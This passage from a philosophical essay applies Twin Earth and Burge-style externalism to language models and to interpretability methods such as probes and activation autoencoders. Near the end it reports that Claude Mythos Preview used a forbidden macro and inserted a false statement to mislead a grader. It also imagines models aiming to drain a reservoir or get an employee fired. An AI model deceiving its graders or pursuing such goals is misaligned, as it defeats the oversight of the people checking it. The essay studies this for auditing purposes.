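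Games could be an exception. Suppose that the random text includes lists of legal Othello moves, and that a model trained on them keeps track of the board as Othello-GPT does. Nobody played these games, but under the rules a list of moves determines a position, wherever the list came from. So the model's vectors arguably represent Othello positions. The same might be true of arithmetic. If so, a model trained on random text could represent numbers but not water.

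Theories based on internal structure treat all four files alike. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3, a text-only model, how some words for shades of red correspond to numerical color codes. GPT-3 could then predict the codes for blues, which suggests that it had learned how colors relate to one another. A chance duplicate of GPT-3 would do equally well. If matching the world's structure is enough to represent it, the duplicate represents colors even though no training produced it.

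But Goldstein and Levinstein warn that structure may not be enough, because several sets of things in the world can have the same structure. H2O and XYZ are an extreme example. Cojocariu makes a related point by comparing a photograph of a cat with an AI-generated picture that looks exactly like it. The two have the same structure, but only the photograph is connected to a particular cat. Cojocariu thinks language models are like the generated picture. The comparison seems to fit the chance-made file better, though, since Cojocariu accepts that a trained model's weights have real causes in the world. A structural account can also include history, and the philosopher Iwan Williams uses training history in his.

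History can matter even when both models were trained on human text. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine two models with the same weights. One was pretrained and then fine-tuned, while the other was only pretrained and happened to end up with those weights. On their account, the model without fine-tuning has only whatever content pretraining can provide. The same vector could therefore be about water in one model but not in the other, even though both learned from people who drank H2O.

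### Putting the chance-made model to use

Suppose a company on Earth finds the chance-made file and offers it as a chatbot. A user asks whether the water in an old kettle is safe to drink, and the model replies that the water is fine but the kettle has limescale. If a model can pick up a word's reference from a prompt, as Koch allows, "water" in the reply refers to H2O from the first day. But the user didn't mention limescale, so the word "limescale" has no history here except through the token list.

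On selection theories, conversation alone may not give functions to the states of a chatbot that was never trained. Swampman learns from every glass it drinks, but a chatbot's weights stay the same however its answers turn out, so no state survives because it was useful. But when a prompt includes examples of a task, the calculations inside a model can resemble training, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think this may give its activations functions that last only as long as the chat.

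The company's decision to keep the file might count as selection. If the company had generated a huge number of files at random and deleted the ones that gave bad answers, the process would look a lot like evolution, with random variation followed by the survival of what works. Unlike the Earth model that a company chose to run on Twin Earth, this file had no earlier training. But the company chose the file as a whole, so there is little reason to assign a function to any particular vector. Evolution also selects whole animals, but over many generations it can favor those with better hearts.

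Fine-tuning is the most direct way to give the model content. Coelho Mollo and Millière say this could happen relatively quickly, and that even a brief learning history would begin to establish functions that involve the world, but they don't say how brief. A single update can change almost all of the 7 billion weights, but it is hard to believe that one ranking of two answers about water could give content to the model's vector for "volcano". Content more plausibly develops gradually, as feedback comes to depend on particular vectors. Swampman might likewise have thoughts about coffee by the end of its first morning but none about uranium for years.

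This model already answers as well as a fully trained one, so feedback may have little to correct. A selection theorist can still say that its states acquire functions when feedback preserves them. Similarly, an externalist can say that fine-tuning the Earth model on Twin Earth text changes what "water" refers to, even if the weights stay the same.

Suppose the company sends a copy of the chance-made file to Twin Earth, and developers on both planets fine-tune it with the same questions and rankings. The two files remain identical. Under a selection theory that distinguishes the two liquids, the vector for "water" represents neither at first, but comes to represent H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. If the fine-tuning only reinforces what the model already does, its answers won't change, and users on both planets will have no way to tell when its states began to be about anything.

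## Communities that use one word differently

On Twin Earth, two people who are alike inside refer to different liquids because the liquids around them differ. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that such people can differ in what they think even if the things around them are the same, as long as their communities use a word differently. His argument is the main basis for social externalism, the view that what a person means by a word depends partly on how their community uses it. The argument suits language models well because they are trained on a great deal of what people write.

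### The patient's thigh

Burge describes a man who has had arthritis for years. The man knows that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

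Burge then supposes that the same man had lived in a community where doctors, dictionaries and well-informed laypeople also use "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Up to the moment he speaks to the doctor, his life, his body, his pains and all the words he has heard and spoken are exactly the same as in the first case. He picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody ever told him whether it could apply to a thigh.

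In the imagined community, the word "arthritis" refers to a wider group of ailments, which philosophers sometimes call "tharthritis". Burge concludes that the patient there has beliefs about tharthritis and none about arthritis. When he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is right, whereas the actual patient is wrong.

A chemist could find the difference between Earth and Twin Earth by analyzing what is in the lakes, but a doctor who examined the two patients' thighs would find the same ailment in both and would have to look in a dictionary to find the difference. The argument also doesn't need a word for a natural kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* points out that Burge thought a word for an artifact, a color or a social role would work as well.

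### Did he have the concept of arthritis?

Some philosophers reply that the patient misunderstands "arthritis" too badly to have his community's concept. They think he has his own concept, which covers the ailment in his thigh, and that he would have the same one in either community. On their view, he is wrong only about which word other people use for it.

Frances (2016), in *The Dual Concepts Objection to Content Externalism*, sets out a detailed version of this objection in order to reject it. Alf is a teenager who has heard of arthritis but doesn't know what it is. He says "Uncle Bob had arthritis". Later he goes to medical school, learns that arthritis is inflammation of the joints and wrongly decides that the word has two meanings, as "bank" does. He now says "Uncle Bob had arthritis" when he thinks of what his mother told him, and "Uncle Bob didn't have arthritis" when he thinks of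 his textbooks. The objection runs as follows:

1. Alf is confused but not irrational, so he must associate two different concepts with "arthritis".
2. The concept he learned at medical school is the concept of arthritis.
3. So the concept he uses when he remembers his childhood is a different one.
4. He already had that concept as a teenager, and no other for the word, so at that age he had no beliefs about arthritis.
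5. Anyone who doesn't know the definition could become confused in the same way. So Burge was wrong to say that such people have beliefs about arthritis.

Frances answers that the same reasoning would apply to gold. Someone who knows gold only as a yellow metal might hear from apparent experts that the pure element called "gold" is almost white, and might conclude that there are two substances with that name. If the objection were sound, this person would never have had the concept of gold, and almost no one before modern chemistry would have had it either. Frances thinks this is plainly false, so he concludes that one of the objection's premises is false. He traces the mistake to the word "concept". Alf has two sets of ideas about arthritis but doesn't realize that both concern the same condition.

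This is a good reply to anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict on water but not Burge's on arthritis. It is weaker against someone who rejects both. That person can say that people before modern chemistry had a concept of a heavy yellow metal, not our concept of gold. But Frances guesses that hundreds of millions of English speakers don't know the definition of "arthritis", and the same reasoning would deny that they believe arthritis is painful, which is odd.

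### Two models that have read no doctors

In the language model version, two communities differ only in how their doctors define "arthritis". Doctors in the strict community use the word only for ailments of the joints, while doctors in the broad community also use it for some ailments of the muscles. Developers in each community train a model on text written by laypeople. If the two collections of text match word for word and the developers use the same settings, the models have the same weights. Suppose both models then write "Arthritis can occur in the thigh". According to social externalism, the sentence is false when the strict community's model writes it and true when the broad community's model does.

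This version doesn't require anyone to invent a new chemistry, but the developers would have to remove every passage that bears on whether arthritis can occur outside the joints. Such passages would appear in laypeople's writing as well as in medical textbooks and dictionaries, because laypeople repeat what doctors tell them. In the strict community, a man like Burge's patient goes home and writes that the pain in his thigh turned out not to be arthritis. In the broad community, his counterpart writes that the doctor has confirmed that it is. "Thigh" would therefore occur near "arthritis" in different ways in the two collections. Once all these passages were removed, the remaining text could match by coincidence.

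Doctors might determine what the models' words mean even if the models were trained on no text by doctors. One argument for this is that the models learned the word from lay writers who would have accepted a doctor's correction. Filtering the doctors' definitions out of the text doesn't change the word's history. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who think that a word's meaning requires an intention, reject the principle behind this argument, which they call "weak deference".

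Ordinary training text contains the doctors' definitions as well as the patients' complaints. Two models trained on everything the two communities had written would therefore differ internally, as would models trained on the two planets' modern text. A broadly trained model may also understand the word better than most of the people whose text it was trained on. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but a model trained on botany books can describe how their leaves differ. For such words, the model is like an expert who has never seen a patient or a tree, and it doesn't need to rely on anyone else's understanding as Burge's patient does.

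### Butlin on chatbots and bare language models

Mandelkern and Linzen mention the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who argued in 2021 that externalism allows chatbots, but not bare language models, to refer to things. His main example is a chatbot that asks people about their symptoms and recommends what to do. He asks whether it could share the human concepts of a rash or a headache, which it would need to understand its users.

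The first part of the argument is about what a system can represent. Butlin, like the selection theorists, thinks this depends on the functions of the system's parts, and derives those functions from what the whole system is for. The medical chatbot succeeds if it gives the right advice, which depends on what is wrong with the user, so to do this well it would need to keep track of rashes and swellings. A bare language model such as GPT-3 succeeds if it continues a text in a likely way, so it needs to keep track only of words.

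Butlin doesn't count GPT-3's score of about 64% on one trivia test as evidence that it represented the facts. A model can give the right name for an English king because sentences containing that name are common. Butlin also thinks that what a system represents depends on the purpose for which people made or modified it, so finding a medical use for GPT-3 afterward wouldn't change what it represents.

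The second part explains how a chatbot that can represent rashes and headaches could have the same concepts of them as people do, even though it has never had either. Butlin appeals to social externalism, and considers three accounts of how people share concepts through language:

- A speaker may defer to experts. Suppose a chatbot calls a mark from a felt-tip pen a "tattoo", and the user corrects it. If it then changes how it uses the word, it defers in much the same way as Burge's patient.
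- A speaker may take it for granted that a word stands for the same thing whenever other people use it. A chatbot can treat a user's word "shingles" in this way.
- A speaker may use other people's reports to keep track of things. A chatbot could have an internal symbol that becomes active when users report headaches, much as someone who can't recognize a bird's call might rely on a friend who can.

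Butlin thinks each of these would work for chatbots if it works for people. One objection is that a chatbot has never felt pain. Butlin replies that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, certainly understood English, and that differences in experience don't generally prevent people from sharing concepts.

The second part of the argument is more convincing than the first. By Butlin's own standard, fine-tuning a language model for accuracy could give it a purpose beyond producing likely text, and even a bare model may need to represent more than words to predict text well. Søgaard compares five positions on the subject and prefers a sixth, which ascribes meaning to both bare models and chatbots.

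On Butlin's view, neither of the models trained on lay text would have a concept of arthritis at first. If developers in each community turned their model into a medical chatbot, each chatbot could come to share the local doctors' concept. But the two chatbots might still be identical, in which case each would accept a correction from doctors in either community. Their deference therefore can't explain why one has the strict concept and the other the broad one. That difference would have to come from the people each chatbot learned from or now talks to.

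### Whose usage counts?

Burge's patient belongs to one community whose doctors agree with each other, but real communities are less uniform and have less definite borders. In *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, Lassiter (2008) gives the example of the Indo-Aryan languages, where speech differs slightly from one village to the next all the way from Assam to Afghanistan. Neighbors can always understand one another, but people at opposite ends can't, and there is no natural place to draw a border.

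Lassiter also extends Burge's story. The patient, now named Jim, tells his wife about the arthritis in his thigh, and the mistake spreads to their children and then through the neighborhood. At some point the new use may stop being a mistake, but no particular number of speakers seems to mark that point. Words do change this way. "Bead" once meant "prayer", and it probably acquired its present meaning because people counted their prayers on strings of beads and others misunderstood what they were counting.

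Lassiter solves this by starting from the individual speaker. What Jim means by "arthritis" depends on whom he would defer to about the word if he had the relevant information. If he would accept a doctor's correction, he was wrong all along, even if he never sees one. If he would use the word in the doctor's way at the clinic and in his own way at home, it has two meanings for him.

It is hard to say whom a language model would defer to. One candidate is the people who wrote its training text, the natural choice for anyone who thinks a word's history determines its reference, but they often disagree with each other.

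Another candidate is the company that trained the model. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that a model's sentences can be true or false because its designers built it to give true answers. It compares the model to a thermostat, which has no intentions but whose display can be true because someone designed it to show the temperature. This comparison supports choosing the company, since a thermostat made to show Fahrenheit is not wrong when a visitor reads the number as Celsius. However, developers decide the meanings of very few words. They presumably want the model to use the rest as people do, which does not settle whose usage it should follow.

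The third candidate is the present user, which could mean either the user's own understanding of a word or the meaning it has in the user's community. The community's meaning is the better choice. If a man in the strict community tells a chatbot that he has arthritis in his thigh, the chatbot can correct him only if it uses the word as his doctors do, because if its word took on his meaning, there would be nothing to correct. A model from the strict community could do harm if used in the broad one. It might tell a patient there that the pain in her thigh can't be arthritis, and she might not go back for the treatment her doctor had prescribed under that name.

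### How much is a billion?

The three candidates can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake, as with the word "billion". In American English, it means a thousand million, or 10⁹. In older British English it meant a million million, or 10¹², as the Spanish *billón* still does. British writers now generally use the American sense. No research could show that one of these is the true meaning, since both numbers exist and people need words for both.

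Suppose an American company trains a model on British books in which "billion" always means a million million, but publishes a guide saying that its products use the word for a thousand million. A user asks how long a light year is, and the model answers, as one of the books did, that it is nearly six billion miles. The actual distance is about 5.9 million million miles. The user then pastes in a recent American article, and the model repeats the article's statement that the Earth is more than four billion years old. The actual age is about 4,500 million years.

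| Whose usage determines the meaning | A billion is | A light year is nearly six billion miles. | The Earth is more than four billion years old. |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writers of the training text | 10¹² | True | False |
| The company | 10⁹ | False | True |
| A user who follows American usage | 10⁹ | False | True |
| A user who follows older British usage | 10¹² | True | False |

Every row makes one of the sentences false, although both were true in their original sources. We could avoid this by saying that "billion" means something different in each sentence, depending on its source. That would accurately describe how the word was used, but it would be of little use to a user who can't tell that its meaning has changed between answers. If the user asked the model to calculate with both numbers, the result could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

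The usage of the user's community seems the best standard here, at least when the conversation shows what it is. The user has to act on the answer, and a human expert who knew both senses would adapt to the listener or write "million million". The company's guide could also determine the sense if users knew about it. When a prompt gives no clue about the user, the only standard left is the writers' usage. But it would be strange if the user's nationality alone made a model's answer true, so one could also argue that the model has failed to make clear which number it means.

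With "billion", unlike "arthritis", sums and statistics in the text show which number the writers mean, so models trained on such text from the two communities would learn different connections for the word. Only loose uses, such as "billions of stars" or "I've told you a billion times", could be the same in both communities.

### What models know about regional usage

To use words as the user's community does, a model has to know how that community talks. Several recent studies have tested models' knowledge of regional vocabulary, mostly with models older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

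Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American forms were more common in all six pretraining datasets they examined and in all 21 datasets used for later training. Where the two varieties use different words, the American word accounted for 61% to 75% of uses in the pretraining text. Nayeem and Rafiei also classified models' answers to encyclopedic questions as American or British in style. When they requested only "English", 79% of GPT-4o's answers were American, and 45% were still American when they requested British English.

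Even StableLM 2, a small model from a British developer, gave American-style answers to 74% of the same questions by default and to 70% when asked for British English. It also splits all the words on the list into tokens exactly as GPT-4 does. These results concern spelling, phrasing and word choice, not meaning. A model could write "colour" and "lorry" and still use "billion" in the American sense.

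Models' knowledge of Spanish is similarly uneven. *It's the same but not the same* (2025) used 30 multiple-choice questions to test whether models could distinguish seven varieties of Spanish. Kawasaki (2026), in *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries*, used a database of 934 items, such as the word for a car, which is mainly *coche* in Spain and *carro* in much of Latin America. When Kawasaki asked ten models whether people in a given country used a given word, the most accurate was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second test, models had to pick all the words a country uses for something. Nine of the ten did best on Spain, and all ten did worst on Chile. The countries' rankings depended partly on the type of question. Equatorial Guinea came last on average in the first test but third in the second.

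Some dialects are much less familiar to models. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) asked models to define words from the dialect of the German city of Mainz. On average they got 4% right, and the best model got 6%, compared with an average of 87% for English words. With these words, ordinary models are in much the same position as Burge's patient, without anyone having filtered their training text to put them there. The study counts their definitions as wrong because they don't match what people in Mainz mean. It is more natural to say that each model has misunderstood the Mainz words than to say, as an internalist could, that it has its own concept for each one.

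None of these tests shows whether a model distinguishes the senses that two communities give one word. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) comes closer. It lists 511 words, such as "toe" and "met", that Dutch and English spell alike but use with different meanings, and 2,806 that share both spelling and meaning. But the surrounding words nearly always show which language a sentence is in. Texts by strict and broad patients would give no such clue. Researchers could test whether a model can distinguish senses in that case by training models on a single language after filtering out everything that reveals which sense the writers intend.

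Models may also change the usage they learn from. *Technohybridism* (2026) discusses what happens to a community's use of words once the output of models becomes part of it. Suppose chatbots in the strict community keep writing that arthritis can occur in the thigh. At first this is false. If enough patients repeat it, and doctors and dictionary editors eventually accept the usage, the same sentence will be true, even if nobody has changed the models' weights. Sentences about "beads" on a string became true through a similar change, since "bead" once meant "prayer".

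## What interpretability methods can read from the twin models

Interpretability researchers look inside a model to explain what it is doing. Anthropic uses some of their methods to check new Claude models before release. But if the twin models' word "water" refers to two different liquids, none of these methods can show it, because the models are internally identical. Nor will any future method that uses only a model's weights and activations.

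### The same numbers give the same result

Let W be a model's weights and A its activations on some prompt. Let R be any procedure that takes these numbers and returns a result, such as a label, a score or a paragraph of description. The twins have the same weights, and the same activations on the same prompt, so

R(W, A) for the Earth model = R(W, A) for the Twin Earth model.

If R returns "H2O" for the Earth model, it also returns "H2O" for its twin, and an externalist will say that one of these answers is wrong. If R uses random numbers, it could return different answers for the twins, but it could also do that on two runs with a single model. Giving R the models' outputs doesn't help, because the twins write the same text.

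The limit also applies to the medical models trained on matching lay text from the strict and broad communities, and to the trained model and the duplicate of it that arose by chance. It doesn't apply to models trained on the two planets' modern text, because those models' weights differ, or to a procedure that also uses another input, such as a record of where the training text came from.

### Where a label comes from

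Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves that name squares but never colors, so the colors in the probes' answers came from the researchers. Black moves first in Othello. Suppose that on Twin Earth white moves first and the four starting discs have their colors swapped. The lists of legal games would be the same on both planets, so developers could train identical models on them. Researchers on Earth would label one of a probe's answers "black", researchers on Twin Earth would label the same answer "white", and both would be right about the games on their own planet.

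To identify a "water feature," a researcher collects passages about water, finds a pattern of activations that is strong in those passages and weak in others, and labels it "water." The label is a word in the researcher's language, so on the externalist view it refers to H2O if the researcher comes from Earth. A colleague on Twin Earth would find the same pattern and use the same word, but mean XYZ. Each label is correct for the local model because the researcher comes from the same planet as the people who wrote the model's training text. If the researcher from Earth analyzed the Twin Earth model without knowing where it came from, the label would be wrong even though every measurement was correct.

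*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) treats interpretability as a search for relations between a model's internal organization and the descriptions available to human investigators. Researchers usually need contrasting examples to choose between descriptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a representation one of cats and not of dogs or cat-shaped things. A researcher can make some progress by showing an image model a toy cat, which is cat-shaped but not a cat. The equivalent test for the twin models would use a passage about the other planet's liquid, but in text from before the 1780s, the passages about the two liquids have exactly the same words.

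### Information and use

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) sorts interpretability methods by what they assume about representation. Under many philosophical theories, what a state represents depends on the information it carries, how it is used, or both. A state carries information about cats if it is active when cats are present and inactive when they aren't. Its use is what it causes. If amplifying the state makes the model talk about cats, that is some evidence that it represents cats.

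Probes test what information a model's activations contain. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained simple probes to estimate the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of models including Llama 2. The estimates were good enough to suggest that the activations were arranged partly like a map. But Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that such resemblances are easy to find and can mislead. People mention neighboring towns in similar contexts, so a model that tracked only how place names occur in text might have activations that resemble a map without using them as one.

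To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and check how the output changes. In another 2023 experiment, which Williams describes, Chen and colleagues moved two older models' activations for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activations closer to those values helped only slightly.

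Williams has two reservations about this result. Chen and colleagues judged answers by whether they were true, although training had rewarded these models only for predicting text. They also didn't test the rival explanation. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the facts or the word statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Capital cities would be a good subject, because "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra".

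Researchers can also use interventions to find where a model stores a fact. Kevin Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 with a model called GPT-J, as Chalmers explains:

1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris".
2. They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", and the model stopped answering "Paris".
3. They restored the original activations in one part of the network at a time. As one would expect, the last layer before the output did most to bring "Paris" back. After that, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most.
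4. They changed the weights of that middle layer so that the model answered "Rome". It then also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

The edit was fragile, however. When the prompt was "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

Any of these experiments would give the same result on both twins, because the experiments cover only what happens between the prompt and the output, which is the same for both models. The twins differ in where their information comes from and what their outputs lead to. The vector for "water" carries information that came from H2O on Earth and from XYZ on Twin Earth. When a user fills a glass on the model's advice, the vector has helped to fill it with H2O on Earth and with XYZ on Twin Earth. To find these differences, researchers would have to trace the information back to the water the writers encountered,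 or follow the output to the water in the user's glass.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers using a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces a long list of candidate features for researchers to interpret. It is a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activation vectors from a middle layer in which only a few units can be active at once. Because of this limit, many of the units come to represent one recognizable topic each.

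The best-known example is a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the leading models. According to Chalmers, the study's largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, including units for just over half of London's boroughs. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude kept bringing up the bridge. The evidence for calling it a Golden Gate Bridge unit therefore included both the information it carried and how the model used it, though other bridges could also activate it.

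The autoencoder finds its units without labels, but naming them still relies on the researcher's language. Someone has to look at the passages that activate a unit and say what they have in common, and in the 2024 study Claude did much of this work. If researchers on both planets trained the same autoencoder on the twins' activations, they would get the same units. A local person or model would then name them, and the name "water" would mean something different on each planet.

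### Describing activations in words

The newest methods produce sentences. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An Activation Oracle's prompt contains the activations and a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" The training set had about a million examples, with questions about instructions the other model had received, yes-or-no classification questions, and questions about which words came just before or after.

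They then tested whether an oracle could identify information that did not appear in the text. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 models to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the secret word from the models' activations 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

The oracle's training examples include the question "Is this statement true?", and the correct answers have to come from somebody's knowledge of the world. An oracle trained with answers from Earth would learn Earth's facts. If it were asked whether the twins' activations for "water" represent H2O or XYZ, it would give the same answer for both models, and its own training would determine which answer that was.

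Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. One model turns an activation vector h into a written description z, and a second model turns the description back into a vector, r(z). Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors,

‖h − r(z)‖².

A good description therefore has to preserve much of the information in the original vector. The trained systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the vectors.

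This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. If the first model wrote "sand" wherever it now writes "water", and the second model learned to read "sand" as it now reads "water", the distance would be the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep the descriptions readable partly by starting both models on summaries that Claude wrote of other text, so the descriptions begin in Claude's English. When they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the reconstructions became only slightly worse, which suggests that the models were not using a private code.

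The starting summaries can greatly affect how plausible the final descriptions are. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a test on a small model in which Claude deliberately wrote bad guesses for the starting stage. The resulting system reconstructed vectors almost as well as one that started from sensible guesses, accounting for 68% of the variation instead of 70%. But only 0.7% of the claims in its descriptions were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the other system. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many false claims in the descriptions from their larger systems. They recommend relying more on themes that recur across several tokens than on single details.

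Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 uses information that their method reads from its activations. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model usually rhymed it with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model's next line then ended in a word such as "mouse" or "house".

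In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore searched the training data and found prompts translated into English beside answers left in the original language. Activations can thus give clues about a model's history if that history affected the weights, but the difference between the twins' histories did not affect theirs.

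In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions contain knowledge that a model has but can't state. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, passages from books written between 1700 and 1920 and asked it which of three periods each passage came from. They also gave it descriptions of a few of its own activations from the same passages. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the passages. It also did better with descriptions when asked for the ages of bloggers and the native languages of essay writers.

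A similar test could show which planet a passage of modern text came from. It couldn't do so for matching passages from before the 1780s, because the model would have the same activations for both. Longer training wouldn't necessarily improve the descriptions for such tests. In Bazzani and Mossing's experiments, scores on the book test fell after the early stages of training, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

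The table shows what each method measures and why its result might contain the word "water".

| Method | What it measures | Source of the word "water" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information | Labels on the examples used to train the probe |
| Intervention | Use | The researcher's reading of how the output changes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Information, and use if someone amplifies a unit | A person's or model's reading of the passages that activate the unit |
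| Activation Oracle | Information | The oracle's own training text and its labeled questions |
| Natural language autoencoder | Information, and use if someone edits the description | The describing model's training text and Claude's summaries |

### A truth probe on two planets

Suppose researchers test a truth probe, like those in the experiments on invented facts, on 1,000 sentences. Of these, 980 have the same truth value on both planets, and the other 20, such as "Water is H2O" and "There is no water on Earth", are true on one planet and false on the other. Because the twins have the same activations, the probe classifies every sentence the same way for both.

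A probe that is right about all 1,000 sentences on Earth is wrong about 20 of them on Twin Earth, where it scores 98%. No other probe can do better on average. Let a be the number of the 980 shared sentences that a probe classifies correctly, and b the number of the other 20 that it classifies correctly on Earth. On Twin Earth it is right about the remaining 20 − b. Its average score is

[(a + b) + (a + 20 − b)] / 2,000 = (2a + 20) / 2,000.

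The largest possible value of a is 980, which gives 1,980 / 2,000, or 99%. The value of b cancels out, so the researchers can raise the score on one planet only by lowering it on the other.

A loss of 1% would be easy to overlook, since even the Othello probes had a higher error rate. But the loss depends on the test. If half of the test sentences were true on one planet and false on the other, the best possible average accuracy would be 75%. Better probes and larger models wouldn't raise this limit, but giving the probe information about which planet the training text came from would remove it.

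This limit applies to probes for truth, but not to probes for what a model accepts as true. If both twins accept "Water is H2O", a probe for acceptance can give the correct result for both, and it can do the same for all 1,000 sentences on both planets. The tests of models trained on invented facts measured something closer to acceptance, so a model could pass them even when the sentence was false.

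Researchers can also be wrong about what a model represents even when the probe scores highly. "Water is wet" is among the 980 sentences, and the probe correctly classifies it as true for both models. But if researchers from Earth report that the Twin Earth model represents water as wet, an externalist will say that they have named the wrong liquid. The score measures only whether the probe correctly classifies sentences as true or false, so it doesn't reflect this error.

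### Does interpretability research assume that content is internal?

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Cappelen and Dever accuse interpretability research of assuming that a system's content is inside it. They think that if externalism is true, researchers who look only inside are looking in the wrong place. They compare content to the value of a coin, which depends on more than the piece of metal. They concede that internal states partly determine content.

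The charge fits some of the language researchers use. A claim to have found a model's concept of water in a particular layer sounds as if the concept could be identified from the layer alone. But the methods don't require that. Researchers choose passages about water, label them with words that people use for water, and check the results against facts about the world. They usually assume that they and the model's training text come from the same environment, which has been safe because every language model so far has learned from text written on Earth. Cappelen and Dever could reply that this supports their point, since the researchers supplied the connection to water rather than finding it in the network.

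Studying the twins' behavior instead of their internals wouldn't help distinguish them. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) start from observations of ChatGPT and argue that it is a complete cognitive agent. Even if they are right, observers who saw only the twins' conversations would have no more reason to think "water" refers to H2O for one model than for the other.

Chalmers considers externalism as an objection to what he calls propositional interpretability, which aims to explain a model in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be hot. Ideally, researchers would have a "thought log" that listed these attitudes over time. A log for a chess program might record that the program's goal is to win and that it gives a certain move an 80% chance of winning. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because if "kill" and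 "humans" are both active, a model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

On an externalist view, a log entry about water would depend on the model's environment. Chalmers offers three ways to deal with this. An interpretability method could take facts about the environment as a further input, it could report only narrow content, or it could combine the two, using environmental facts where researchers have them and fairly narrow descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

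### Which reply serves which purpose

Narrow content is enough to predict what a model will write, but judging whether its sentences are true also requires facts about the environment. One fact was enough in the truth-probe example. Chalmers warns that it may be hard to say in advance which facts the method should include, and that researchers may not know some of them. For a real model, they might need to know where a document came from or which product a customer's message was about.

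Auditors most want to read a model's goals, and narrow content is enough for many of these. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead it. An auditor can act on this evidence without settling any question about Twin Earth.

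Even when a goal is about water, an auditor may not need to know which liquid it concerns. Suppose each twin controls a town's reservoir, and an auditor finds that each has the goal of draining the town's water. Each will open the corresponding valve, and both towns will run dry. If a company moved the Earth model to Twin Earth, someone might say that its goal still concerned H2O, so draining a reservoir of XYZ wouldn't achieve it, but the town would have the same reason to switch the model off.

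The environment matters more when a goal concerns a particular person. Suppose two companies run copies of the same model, and each company has an employee named Maria. Both copies receive identical messages and form the goal of getting Maria fired. The internal readings are the same, so an auditor who wants to warn the right Maria has to know which company the activations came from. Chalmers's third reply is the most practical here. A log entry such as "the person these messages call Maria" is correct at both companies, and the auditor can use it to find the right person.

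"The clear liquid around here" works in the same way if the auditor specifies in the log that "here" means where the writers of the training text lived. It doesn't matter whether the model has a "here" of its own, because the description is the auditor's.

Finding out whether a state is a goal at all is a more pressing problem. Chalmers notes that probes suit states like beliefs, because researchers can train probes on sentences they already know to be true or false. There is no comparable list of a model's real goals. For an auditor who reads "drain the reservoir" in a log, knowing whether the model wants this, fears it or is only considering it matters far more than knowing the liquid's chemical formula.

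### Similar representations in different models

Researchers also compare the internal representations of different models. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent things more similarly as they improve, even if they have different designs or learned from different kinds of data. Their proposed explanation is that the models are all approximating the same underlying reality.

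Researchers measure this alignment by giving two models the same inputs and comparing the relations among the resulting vectors, much as Grindrod and colleagues did with word vectors. Some measures compare all the distances among each model's vectors, while others count only how many of each input's nearest neighbors the models share.

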